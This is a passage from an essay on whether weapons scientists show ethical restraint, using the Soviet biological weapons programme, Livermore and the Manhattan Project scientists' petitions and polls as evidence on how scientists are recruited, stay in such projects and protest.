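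Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant protein chemist with many contacts in the West, saw how far behind his country was. He was also a skilled politician. He had joined the Communist Party at 28, became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in his mid-thirties, and was soon one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee that national defence required using modern biotechnology for weapons. The evidence is second-hand. It comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who later defected, who had heard about the memorandum's contents from friends in the Academy.

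According to Zilinskas, Ovchinnikov was "playing the military card", because weapons were the quickest way to get money for biology. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that if scientists offered the Central Committee ten drugs, nobody would support them, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists said that he had no personal interest in such weapons and wanted political power and money to distribute to scientists he favoured.

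The military needed persuading. Alibek and Handelman (1999) write in *Biohazard* that the generals preferred explosive weapons to invisible germs. Ovchinnikov gave Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev private lectures on genetics and warned officials about falling behind the West. His main ally in the armed forces was General Yefim Smirnov, a physician and former health minister who had championed biological weapons for years. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff made the final decision, so Ovchinnikov did not bring about the programme alone. Still, like Fritz Haber with chlorine, he was a leading scientist who urged a weapon on doubtful officers.

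According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing such weapons. The convention came into force in March 1975, and the programme violated it from then on.

Ovchinnikov got much of what he wanted. A government edict in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Max Perutz wrote in The New York Review of Books that by the time Ovchinnikov died in his early fifties, he had obtained the equivalent of about $100 million for a huge new institute near Moscow. Nothing suggests that he wished to harm anyone, and he helped Soviet biology recover from Lysenko. The argument from character does not account for people like him, who may support a weapon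 because it will bring money to a field they care about.

### How the programme recruited scientists

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which the government founded in 1973. Officially it was a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, but it took orders from the army's Fifteenth Directorate.

In April 1975 Ken Alibek, who eventually became the programme's second-in-command, was a medical student and officer cadet named Kanatjan Alibekov. In *Biohazard* he recalls that a man came to his institute in the Siberian city of Tomsk that month to meet students who had specialised in infectious diseases. The man, who interviewed him for less than ten minutes, said he worked for an organisation attached to the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, and that the job had "something to do with biological defense". Alibek, who was 25, assumed that this was not the whole truth but was too flattered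 to care.

Alibek already had some idea of what the work might be. For an earlier course, he had studied a disease outbreak among German troops in 1942 and concluded that the Red Army had caused it. His professor told him never to repeat this. Alibek came away fascinated by disease as a weapon, and he thought it plainly right to use any available weapon against an enemy who threatened to annihilate his country.

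In this case the programme did most of the selecting. The recruiter wanted students who enjoyed research and had good recommendations, and officials then checked their families for signs of subversion. Neither step tested a recruit's conscience, and the background checks may have excluded people from families with a habit of dissent. Recruits who didn't know the work involved weapons also had no chance to refuse it on principle.

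Ten or fifteen young officers arrived with Alibek that summer at Omutninsk, a remote town where Biopreparat was building a production plant. A KGB officer met each of them alone. He told Alibek that a treaty banned biological weapons and that the Americans had signed it but were lying. Alibek believed him. The conversation took five minutes, and Alibek writes that no official raised an ethical question with him again for the rest of his career.

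The selection process had not removed everyone with scruples. Over drinks in the town's only restaurant, some recruits said they were proud to do secret work for the state, while others were repelled by it. Vladimir Rumyantsev, who had come with Alibek from Tomsk, said, "Kan, we're doctors! How can we do this?"

About four months into his training, Alibek tried to leave. He asked his father, a wounded war veteran, to write to the defence minister to request a transfer closer to home. The minister replied warmly that the young man was doing very important work and the country could not spare him. Alibek felt trapped, and then flattered that such a great man thought him irreplaceable. At his next posting, he and Rumyantsev built a laboratory from scratch with American, British, Japanese and French equipment, and the work interested him so much that he forgot his crisis of conscience. He writes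 that "in the end, no one in our group left the program."

This is only one man's account of a small group, but it is a clear example of the persistence premise failing. Some of the recruits told one another about their moral doubts, and within two years at least two of those doubters were absorbed in the work.

The rewards were considerable. As a senior official, Alibek earned as much as a government minister and had privileges that mattered more than money in the Soviet Union. Pasechnik told Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, that he was 38 when Biopreparat offered him his own institute in Leningrad. He also recalled cynical colleagues who saw no reason to change anything while the job paid so well.

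### Secrecy, and the belief that America was cheating

Most employees knew much less than Alibek did. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, explains that the government gave every secret activity a "legend", or cover story, such as that a plant made pesticides or vaccines. A local official who became curious about a Biopreparat institute would hear that its work was secret because it concerned defence against biological attack. This story was easy to believe because the Soviet Union did have a defensive programme. Very few people had the clearance to learn about the offensive work as a whole.

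Some of these stories were elaborate. Orent reports that the town hall nearest Domaradskij's laboratory displayed a plaque thanking him for better animal vaccines, although he had done no work on them there.

Zilinskas concludes that most of the programme's scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. If so, their failure to object is weak evidence about their character, because someone who thinks he is improving a vaccine sees no harm to object to. Some may have preferred not to ask, and they are hard to distinguish from those who believed the cover story.

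Those who did know the purpose usually justified the work on the grounds that the United States was doing the same. Former scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that they all had to attend KGB briefings on this point. Some found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism, but others seem to have accepted them. When the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, Alibek and his colleagues assumed that it had only hidden the work better.

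American officials may have helped create this belief. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information about chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence, and after November 1969 a double agent passed on the claim that a secret American programme continued. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

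It is unclear how much damage this did. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book, describes the operation as "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg later testified, based on interviews with former officials and senior scientists, that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be true, because leaders who had already decided to go ahead could still have found the false reports useful for persuading others.

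Alibek visited the American sites in December 1991 with an official Soviet delegation. He found dust, flaking paint and rusty doors, and an old weapons plant where biologists were doing research useful for organ transplants. One Soviet colonel stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to check that it was not something more sinister. "We were the victims of our own gullibility," Alibek writes. He now thinks that the most senior Soviet officials must have known the truth all along and used the American threat to create urgency.

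After the trip, Alibek's superior, Yuri Kalinin, attached a summary to the delegation's report claiming that its observations proved the American programme still existed. Alibek resigned from Biopreparat. He had stayed partly because he believed in the American programme, and he left soon after losing that belief, which counts in his favour. But by then he had worked there for almost seventeen years, and the Soviet Union had collapsed.

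### How far to trust the three insiders

Alibek, Domaradskij and Pasechnik are unusually good witnesses because all three held senior posts, but each had reasons to shape his story.

Alibek wrote his book for American readers after defecting to the United States, where he warned about biological terrorism. He had an interest in making the threat look large and his conversion sincere. Members of the British and American team that had inspected Soviet sites told Perutz that the book contained many inaccuracies but did not exaggerate the scale of the programme. One doubtful passage is the opening scene, a 1988 meeting about arming intercontinental missiles with disease agents. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead.

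The unflattering parts of Alibek's account are easier to believe. He admits that he was delighted when a test killed nearly all the monkeys, and that he helped plan how to prepare weapons for attacks on cities without once thinking about the victims. Perutz found Alibek's obliviousness to the consequences of his work one of the most disturbing things about the book.

Pasechnik told Urban that he defected out of "disgust" and a wish to help stop the programme. He also said he learned that the work broke a treaty only after he defected, fourteen years after he took over his institute. That would be surprising for a director, since Alibek says a KGB officer told him about the treaty in his first weeks as a junior recruit, and by 1988 Biopreparat was preparing its institutes for possible foreign inspections. Pasechnik may have been telling the truth, but claiming ignorance of the treaty also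 made him look better.

Alibek, however, remembers that at their last meeting in Leningrad, Pasechnik was depressed about turning 51, unsure that he had accomplished what he wanted, and worried about compulsory retirement at 55. Disappointment and disgust can coexist, and a mixed motive can still produce ethical restraint. Pasechnik also gave up his home and career to defect. His wife was waiting at Moscow airport when he failed to return from a business trip to Paris in October 1989.

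Domaradskij's story is the most useful on self-selection, because he spent 23 years in the Soviet anti-plague system before he worked on weapons. He also had reason to dislike the state, since his grandfather and many other relatives had died in Stalin's camps. He told Orent that he joined for the chance to "do science". He and Zhdanov thought of themselves as creating "strains, not weapons", because other people turned the microbes into usable weapons.

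In his memoir, Domaradskij wrote that he first thought about the moral implications of this work while skiing in the woods near his flat. Orent asked him about it when they drove past the place. He replied, through his son-in-law, that it had not given him insomnia or been a spiritual crisis, "just thoughts". Asked what he would do differently, he said he would have run his laboratory the way a rival ran his.

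Orent co-wrote Domaradskij's memoir and calls him a friend, but she doesn't idealize him. She thinks he was driven by a hunger for knowledge. She also admires his courage in speaking publicly about the programme while still living in Russia, where, according to Zilinskas, revealing such secrets can lead to prison. But he spoke out after the work was over, so this can't show that he held back while doing it.

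### Why so few people left

Estimates of the programme's workforce vary. Alibek put it at more than 60,000 people in the late 1980s, about 30,000 of them in Biopreparat, while Pasechnik thought Biopreparat had 25,000. Jonathan Tucker, in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), cites Alibek's figures of about 70,000 in all and 40,000 in Biopreparat, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers.

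Alibek writes that no scientist or technician defected from Biopreparat before Pasechnik. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and so did Sergei Popov, who had taken over Domaradskij's old laboratory. Even thirty defectors among the 9,000 scientists and engineers would be only one in 300.

This number badly underestimates how many people objected. Defecting meant getting permission to travel abroad, abandoning relatives, and betraying a country that many critics of the programme still loved. Others may have declined a job, asked for a transfer or worked slowly, but nobody has counted them. Russia has closed the archives, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas could interview only about a dozen former weapons scientists.

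Coercion is the obvious alternative to bad character as an explanation for why scientists joined. The Soviet state had forced scientists to work before. Joachim Schummer said he knew of no modern case of forced weapons research, but Zilinskas describes how the secret police arrested many microbiologists in the late 1930s to get their expertise cheaply. One had to develop a vaccine as part of a prison research team in a Red Army laboratory. After their release, some willingly continued working at the same institutions.

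By the 1970s the pressure was usually milder, but it persisted. Perutz retells Alibek's story of an engineer named Markin, an expert at disguising waste from the plants, who asked to retire to the collective farm where his mother lived. The local KGB commander complained about having to watch him. Some time later Markin went swimming after drinking heavily and never came back. Alibek asked whether someone had murdered Markin and got no answer. Nobody has shown that it was murder, but a colleague who heard the story might well have decided not to resign.

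Coercion is a better explanation for why people stayed than for why they joined. When Alibek's recruiter asked whether he was interested, he said yes at once. Coercion also doesn't explain enthusiasm. A frightened scientist might do only the minimum, but Alibek looked for ways to improve his results, and Ovchinnikov had lobbied for the programme before anyone could have forced him to take part.

The years after 1991 offer a rough test, because the state had less control over its scientists. Kalinin shouted that Alibek was a traitor and refused him permission to leave, but Alibek left anyway. Thousands of others left too. According to Tucker, Domaradskij's former institute lost 54 percent of its staff between 1990 and 1996, though only 28 percent of its scientists with doctorates. These departures are poor evidence of conscience, since the government had slashed budgets and often failed to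 pay salaries.

Some scientists now had a chance to sell their skills. Domaradskij reported in his memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow, which did not reply. Years later he refused "on principle" an invitation to speak to scientists in Tehran. Iran reportedly offered former weapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month, when a senior Russian scientist's salary averaged about $100 and often went unpaid. Most of those approached said no, although Russian scientists told reporters that at least five colleagues had gone to Iran.

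These refusals are among the best evidence for restraint, because the scientists needed the money and were offered extraordinary sums. In 2014, Leitenberg thought that virtually no proliferation had occurred. But Tucker points out that few Russians wanted to leave their families and live in an alien culture. Some may also have thought it wrong to arm a foreign government, though they had been happy to arm their own. Such scientists are safer than those who will work for anybody, but they can't be relied on to refuse their own government.

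Ignorance, fear and ambition probably all mattered, but nobody can now tell how much each did. If fear was the main reason, the scientists deserve less blame, and the disposition premise might be true of them. The argument from character would still fail, because it also requires the scientists to keep their scruples once inside the project.

### Livermore, where people could choose

The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, contrasts with the Soviet programme because its purpose was public knowledge, protesters gathered at its gates, and a physicist who disliked the work could find another job. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear campaigner, studied its scientists in the late 1980s and described them in *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

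The scientists he studied included liberals as well as conservatives, many went to church, and he did not find them callous as a group. They had usually weighed Livermore against a university or a private company. Livermore attracted them because it offered difficult physics, excellent equipment and good pay, without the struggle for grants and tenure. People with strong objections to nuclear weapons mostly didn't apply, and most applicants had not thought very hard about the ethics of the work beforehand.

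Recruits came to see the work as ethical after they arrived. They learned from colleagues that the purpose of nuclear weapons was to prevent war, so designing reliable ones would save lives. Some thought working on conventional weapons would be worse, because armies actually use them. Security clearances and shared secrets drew newcomers into a community where this view seemed like common sense.

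Gusterson's account depends partly on people's memories of their earlier opinions, which people tend to misremember. Treating belief in deterrence as a mere excuse would also be unfair, since many thoughtful people with no job to protect have held it. But his study suggests that a weapons laboratory can recruit decent, able people without coercing or deceiving them. They can take a job for ordinary reasons and become sincerely convinced that it is right.

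Livermore also shows how self-selection can weaken restraint inside a project. In the earlier example, a state needs a hundred specialists and has a thousand to choose from. If nine hundred refuse on principle, specialists as a group look admirably restrained. But the hundred who accept are the ones who did not object, so the project has fewer critics than it would if the state had chosen its staff by lottery. Self-selection could therefore make the disposition premise true of a profession but false of the members who build the weapon.

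### How hiring can mislead

Even an honest insider can draw the wrong conclusion about how ability relates to scruples, because a project's hiring rules can create a correlation between them that does not exist anywhere else.

Imagine 400 people, half of them able and half less able. Half of each group is scrupulous, so ability and scruples are unrelated. A project hires all the able people because it needs their skill and will put up with their objections. It hires less able people only if they are unscrupulous and will do whatever it asks.

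| Group | In the population | Hired by the project |
|---|---|---|
| Able and scrupulous | 100 | 100 |
| Able and unscrupulous | 100 | 100 |
| Less able and scrupulous | 100 | 0 |
| Less able and unscrupulous | 100 | 100 |

Inside the project, half of the able people are scrupulous and none of the less able ones are. Someone who worked there would notice that every scrupulous colleague was also able, and might conclude that ability makes people scrupulous. The correlation between ability and scruples among the staff is 0.5, far higher than the correlations of about 0.2 that psychologists find between moral reasoning and behaviour. Hiring produced this entire correlation, since ability and scruples are uncorrelated in the population.

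A different rule gives the opposite result. Suppose that able people with scruples turn the project down because they can easily find other jobs, while less able people with the same scruples accept because they need the salary. The project then employs everyone except the able and scrupulous. None of its able staff have scruples, but half of the less able do. The correlation is -0.5, and an insider who noticed it might wrongly conclude that ability makes people less scrupulous.

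The seniority of the Soviet defectors may reflect their opportunities to defect rather than a link between technical mastery and ethical restraint. Pasechnik ran an institute, Alibek was second-in-command of Biopreparat, and Popov headed a laboratory. Senior scientists were more likely to know what the programme was for and to have information that a Western government wanted, and Pasechnik's post gave him the chance to travel. A technician with the same doubts might have had no way to reach a foreign embassy and little to offer if he did.

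## Who stays: the atomic bomb project after Germany's defeat

Ken Alibek resigned from Biopreparat soon after he stopped believing that the United States had a biological weapons programme, which had been his justification for the work. Many scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, also lost their original justification, which was the fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 a German bomb looked very unlikely, and on 8 May 1945 Germany surrendered. If the persistence premise is true, people who had accepted the work only as a defence against Hitler should then have hesitated to continue.

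Germany's defeat created something close to a natural experiment, because it removed the original reason for the work while the people and their employer stayed the same. Byers (2002) writes in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* that it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, so Japan could not simply replace Germany as that reason. The experiment is imperfect because the continuing war with Japan gave people a different reason to finish, and the news about Germany reached them at different times.

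In March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the project, whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard no rumours of it. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. Officials had been considering Japan as a target since at least May 1943, when a committee discussed dropping the first bomb on a concentration of Japanese ships. Scientists who thought they were building a deterrent against Hitler had a narrower purpose in mind than the officials in charge.

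### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who worked in Liverpool under James Chadwick. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he recalled that the possibility of a bomb had tormented him since early 1939. That August he asked his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on one. Wertenstein said he would not do it himself, but that Rotblat had to follow his own conscience. Germany overran Poland within weeks. Rotblat concluded that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a German bomb, and he offered Chadwick his help. In January 1944 he arrived at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb.

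In March, Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living, and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. Niels Bohr, who came to Rotblat's room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, told him that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. In October, Chadwick passed on intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

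Security officers responded with a thick file that accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that they had invented much of it, including meetings on days when he was somewhere else. The head of intelligence admitted that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Nuclear Museum calls him the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

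When Rotblat left the project, his colleagues gave him a farewell party. He could not tell them that he objected to the work, so his departure could hardly influence them.

He had also heard in October 1944 that there was no German bomb project, which most of them had not. The historian Martin Sherwin, who conducted the interview, was surprised, because he thought the news had reached Los Alamos much later. Sherwin mentioned a physicist who was still looking for signs of German bomb work until quite late in the war. Some of the people who stayed into 1945 may therefore have believed for several more months that they were racing Germany.

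When Sherwin asked Rotblat why he had acted differently from the others, Rotblat said that people in any large group will react differently to the same events, and someone is bound to be at the end of the range. He also felt an extra responsibility because he believed he had started the bomb work in Britain.

### Why the others stayed

In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Rotblat described his colleagues' reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity. These scientists badly wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought that debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save many American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to work against its further use once there was peace. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they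 took a stand.

Rotblat thought all these people together were a minority of the scientists, the ones "with a social conscience". He wrote that the majority had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide what to do with it.

This is one man's account, published forty years later. He couldn't discuss the subject with colleagues after announcing that he was leaving, so he relied on earlier conversations and on others long after the war. He gave no counts. Someone who left may also be too harsh on those who stayed, although he was gentler in a 2001 Physics Today article, *The Early Days of Pugwash*. There he attributed much of their decision to stay to inertia, and wrote that the scientists, having gone so far, were eager to see the result.

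A letter from the time supports parts of Rotblat's account. In early July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard asked Edward Teller, who was at Los Alamos, to support a petition about the use of the bomb. Teller declined in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945). He wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and could not claim to have acted only from duty: "I worked because the problems interested me". He also wrote that the accident of having made "this dreadful thing" should not give scientists a say in how to use it. Curiosity and leaving the decision to others are both on Rotblat's list, and Teller admitted to them before the bomb was used.

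Teller also had an argument on the merits. He doubted that any agreement could outlaw a single weapon, and thought the only hope was to get rid of war itself. Using the bomb in combat might convince the public that the next war would be fatal. He said that he should quit if Szilard could persuade him that the moral objections were valid. (Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, transcribes this as "keep working", but "quit" makes more sense, because Teller had just said that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work.)

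Even this letter isn't fully candid. Teller sent a copy to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, with a note saying he believed they agreed on the main points. Years later, in an interview that the Nuclear Museum quotes, Teller said he had wanted to circulate the petition and was ashamed that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it. The letter deserves more weight than this recollection, and it shows no sign that he wanted to circulate the petition.

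### The Franck Report and the reply to it

The strongest protest came from the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory (the Met Lab), which had built the first nuclear reactor. In June 1945 a committee of seven of its scientists sent the War Department the Franck Report, named after the committee's chairman, James Franck, the physicist who had served with Haber's gas troops in the First World War. The other members were Szilard, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg and Joyce Stearns.

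Franck's committee argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that other countries would need to accept international control. The committee proposed showing the bomb to the world first, in a desert or on a barren island. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) called the report a prescient warning about the spread of nuclear weapons. The report is good evidence for C. P. Snow's point that scientists can see some dangers earlier than other people.

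Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that the committee accepted a possible attack on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. He regards its case for a demonstration as tactical rather than ethical. Haber had objected to mustard gas on similar grounds, that other countries would soon have the same weapon. But he was worried about Germany's position in the war, while Franck's committee wanted its own government to give up a military advantage to prevent an arms race. The historian Alice Kimball Smith wrote that the committee's members personally found the moral argument convincing. Their report counts as ethical restraint, in the form of voice, even though they probably chose arguments that they thought would persuade a war department.

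Arthur Compton, the director of the Met Lab, forwarded the report and warned in a covering note that any delay in using the bomb would prolong the war and cause more deaths. The report went to the Interim Committee, a group of officials that had already recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used on Japan as soon as possible. The committee's Scientific Panel consisted of the physicists Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June the panel replied that scientists' opinions were divided, but that it could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

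Wellerstein notes that the project put enormous effort into making its bombs deadlier and no technical effort into working out how a demonstration might be done. When the panel said that it could suggest no suitable demonstration, nobody had seriously tried to design one. The panel may still have been right that a demonstration would fail, since the bomb might not have worked or the Japanese government might have ignored it.

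### The Szilard petition

Szilard, who had helped to start the American bomb project in 1939, now tried to reach the president directly with a petition. His first draft, dated 3 July 1945, condemned the bomb as a means of ruthlessly annihilating cities. In a cover letter to colleagues at other sites, dated 4 July, he observed that people blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and argued that scientists on the project had to speak out.

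The final version of 17 July was milder. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb "unless the terms which will be imposed upon Japan have been made public" and Japan has refused them. Even then, he asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Kirstein is right that this opposition was conditional, but Szilard was asking, on moral grounds, for a step that would delay the attack and might make it unnecessary.

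Seventy people at Chicago, including Szilard, signed his petition. Scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which produced uranium for the bomb and did early work on plutonium, wrote their own versions. *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, by Howard Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, counts 67 names on a version that asked for a demonstration and 18 on another. Two Oak Ridge chemists, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, produced a counter-petition that attacked Szilard as a danger to security and argued that people would come to see the bomb as an everyday weapon.

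Truman never saw any of these papers. Groves kept them for about a week before delivering them to the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, on 1 August. Stimson's staff decided that passing them on would serve no purpose.

### One poll, two opposite readings

Compton also had the Met Lab's scientists polled on what to do with the bomb. The chemist Farrington Daniels sent the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups one at a time. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports that 150 people voted in July, about two thirds of the academic staff in the participating parts of the laboratory.

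| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender at minimum human cost" to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then a "renewed opportunity for surrender before full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Hold "an experimental demonstration in this country, with representatives of Japan present", then offer another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
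| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons", but demonstrate them in public | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapons "as secret as possible" and "refrain from using them in this war" | 3 | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, one of Groves's deputies, added the first two options and later wrote that 61 percent had favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960 the magazine U.S. News & World Report added the second and third options and reported that 72 percent had wanted a demonstration first. Both sums are correct, but Nichols counted the 69 people who chose the second option as supporters of an attack, while the magazine counted them as supporters of a warning.

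The meaning of the vote depends on what those 69 people understood by a "military demonstration". Kirstein notes that the phrase could mean a limited strike on a military target that killed few civilians, but that people often used it as a euphemism for bombing cities. An officer could have described Hiroshima as a military demonstration followed by a three-day chance to surrender. No record shows what the voters had in mind, but most probably did not mean an attack like Hiroshima, because anyone who simply wanted the most effective attack could have chosen the first option.

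Some results don't depend on how the ambiguous phrase is read. Only 15 percent of the scientists chose immediate use in whatever way the military thought best, and 13 percent opposed any military use. Most wanted some restraint but accepted that the bomb might eventually destroy a city. Stopping work was not among the options, and choosing an answer in secret took no courage.

Polls of the American public later that year allow a rough comparison. In a Fortune survey published in December 1945, about 54 percent approved of dropping the two bombs on cities, and another 23 percent wished that the country had quickly used many more. About 14 percent would have dropped one on an unpopulated area first, and fewer than 5 percent would have used none. The National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* reports that in an October poll nearly 70 percent thought atomic weapons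 should never be used again. That question was about future use, so many people could approve of Hiroshima and still hope that no more atomic bombs would be dropped.

The Fortune survey is the better match for the Chicago poll. Even if every vote for a military demonstration meant bombing a city, 39 percent of the Chicago voters wanted either a harmless demonstration first or no military use, compared with about 18 percent of the public. This is some of the better evidence for the disposition premise, because the scientists and the public were considering nearly the same choice.

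The scientists, however, voted while Japan was still fighting and before anyone knew whether the bombs would end the war. The public answered after a victory that many people credited to the bombs, when wishing for a demonstration meant second-guessing a success. The scientists had also spent months thinking about an arms race that most Americans had never heard of, so part of the gap may come from knowledge rather than character. The Met Lab was also the most outspoken part of the project.

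### Whether seniority went with signing

If technical mastery encouraged restraint, the ablest scientists at Chicago should have been the most likely to sign the petition. But Nichols claimed that "the more informed individuals" had refused to sign. His claim is weak evidence because he wanted to discredit the petition, but the signers' job titles are on record.

| Position | Signers |
|---|---|
| Junior scientists, research assistants, a technician and a "computer" (a person who did calculations) | 22 |
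| Associate scientists and research associates | 16 |
| Scientists with no rank in their title, such as "physicist" or "chemist" | 16 |
| Directors, deputies and people with "senior", "principal" or "chief" in their title | 7 |
| Other or unidentified positions | 9 |

The list includes people at every level, from a laboratory technician to an assistant director. Laboratories have more junior scientists than directors, so the list doesn't show whether senior people were more or less willing to sign. That would require knowing how many people at each level did not sign.

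Job titles are also a poor guide to mastery. Eugene Wigner is listed simply as "physicist" and Robert Mulliken as "coordinator of information", and both later won Nobel Prizes. Some people who objected did not sign. Only two of the seven members of Franck's committee, Szilard and Nickson, are on the list. Franck is not, although he had signed a similar plea a month earlier.

The most eminent scientists disagreed about using the bomb. Franck had a Nobel Prize, but so did Compton, Fermi and Lawrence, who advised using it. Those three also sat on a government panel. Officials may have chosen advisers who already agreed with them, or the advisers may have come to share the officials' view. Either way, the scientists with the most influence over the decision showed less restraint than many of their juniors.

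Signing carried some risk. The army later drew up lists that classed the signers as "important" or "not important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the names, suspects that officials used the lists to retaliate. Kirstein finds evidence of surveillance but not of a purge.

### Why Chicago protested more than Los Alamos

Los Alamos produced no report like Franck's and no petition. Because it differed from the Chicago laboratory in several other ways, this alone doesn't show that its scientists cared less.

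The first difference between the Met Lab and Los Alamos was workload. Byers writes that people at the Met Lab had solved most of their main problems, so they had time to think about what would come after the war. Scientists at Los Alamos were racing to assemble the bombs. Shortly before his death, the physicist Richard Feynman told the BBC that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. If he was typical, many people at Los Alamos kept working after Germany's defeat without considering whether to stop.

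Chicago's scientists also had more information about policy and more chances to discuss it. In 1944 a Met Lab committee wrote a long report on the future of nuclear research. Compton told senior staff about the Interim Committee, but apparently didn't tell them it would recommend using the bomb immediately. Younger scientists held seminars despite an army order to meet only in twos and threes. Rotblat remembered evening discussions of world politics at Los Alamos with twenty or more people, sometimes including Bohr and Oppenheimer, but the participants mostly avoided discussing the bomb. By the summer of 1945 the army had also cut off telephone calls to Los Alamos from Chicago and Oak Ridge.

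Oppenheimer thought that scientists had no business putting political pressure on the government, and the petition never circulated at his laboratory. Kirstein writes that he blocked it, whereas Gest found that he only talked Teller out of passing it round. Nobody knows how many people at the laboratory would have signed. At Oak Ridge, where a copy did arrive, people quickly signed it until the military stopped them.

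Eilbert (2025), in *Nucleonics*, argues that personal ethics alone don't explain the Chicago scientists' protest. Historians have relied heavily on the private papers of Met Lab scientists, which makes the scientists' activism look like a series of individual moral awakenings. Eilbert points to the laboratory's plans for its own future. Some of its scientists wanted generous public funding and an end to wartime secrecy, and feared that private companies would monopolise the field. An agreement to control nuclear weapons would have helped them too, because an arms race would keep their research secret. These interests don't make their concern for other people insincere.

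The people who went to Los Alamos may also have been keener on weapons from the start, since nobody assigned scientists to the two sites at random. Even so, workload, information and the director's attitude are enough to explain much of the difference. This is a problem for the persistence premise because it suggests that scruples survive inside a project when people have time to discuss them and a superior who allows it, and whoever runs the project can take away both.

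### James Franck in two wars

Franck's conduct can be compared at different times in his life, between which his technical mastery hardly varied. According to a biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he volunteered as a private in 1914, was wounded, won the Iron Cross and became an officer. He then joined Haber's gas regiment and served as Haber's confidential assistant at the front, reporting to him on the fighting. Franck did help Germany develop defences against gas, as von Hippel (2010) says in *James Franck*, but his work at the front went further than that.

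*Science and Conscience* (2011) recounts that Franck resigned his professorship at Göttingen in 1933 to protest the Nazis' treatment of Jews. He soon emigrated to the United States, and by 1945 he was associate director of the Met Lab's chemistry division. He was therefore helping to build a second terrible weapon while arguing for restraint in its use.

James Franck was an excellent physicist in both wars, so his ability cannot explain why he carried out gas attacks in the first and wrote the Franck Report in the second. McGowan attributes his later sense of responsibility partly to Bohr's influence and partly to his experience with gas. This is plausible, but his circumstances had also changed. In 1915 he was a soldier in his early thirties whose commander admired the weapon. Thirty years later he was 62 and famous, and his director had allowed him to organise a study of the bomb's political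 consequences.

Experience of gas warfare did not affect everyone the same way. James Conant had also worked on poison gas, but he sat on the Interim Committee, so he and Franck were on opposite sides in June 1945.

### The case for those who stayed

Many of Rotblat's colleagues could have defended their decision to stay better than he did on their behalf. His account can make staying look like a failure of nerve or imagination.

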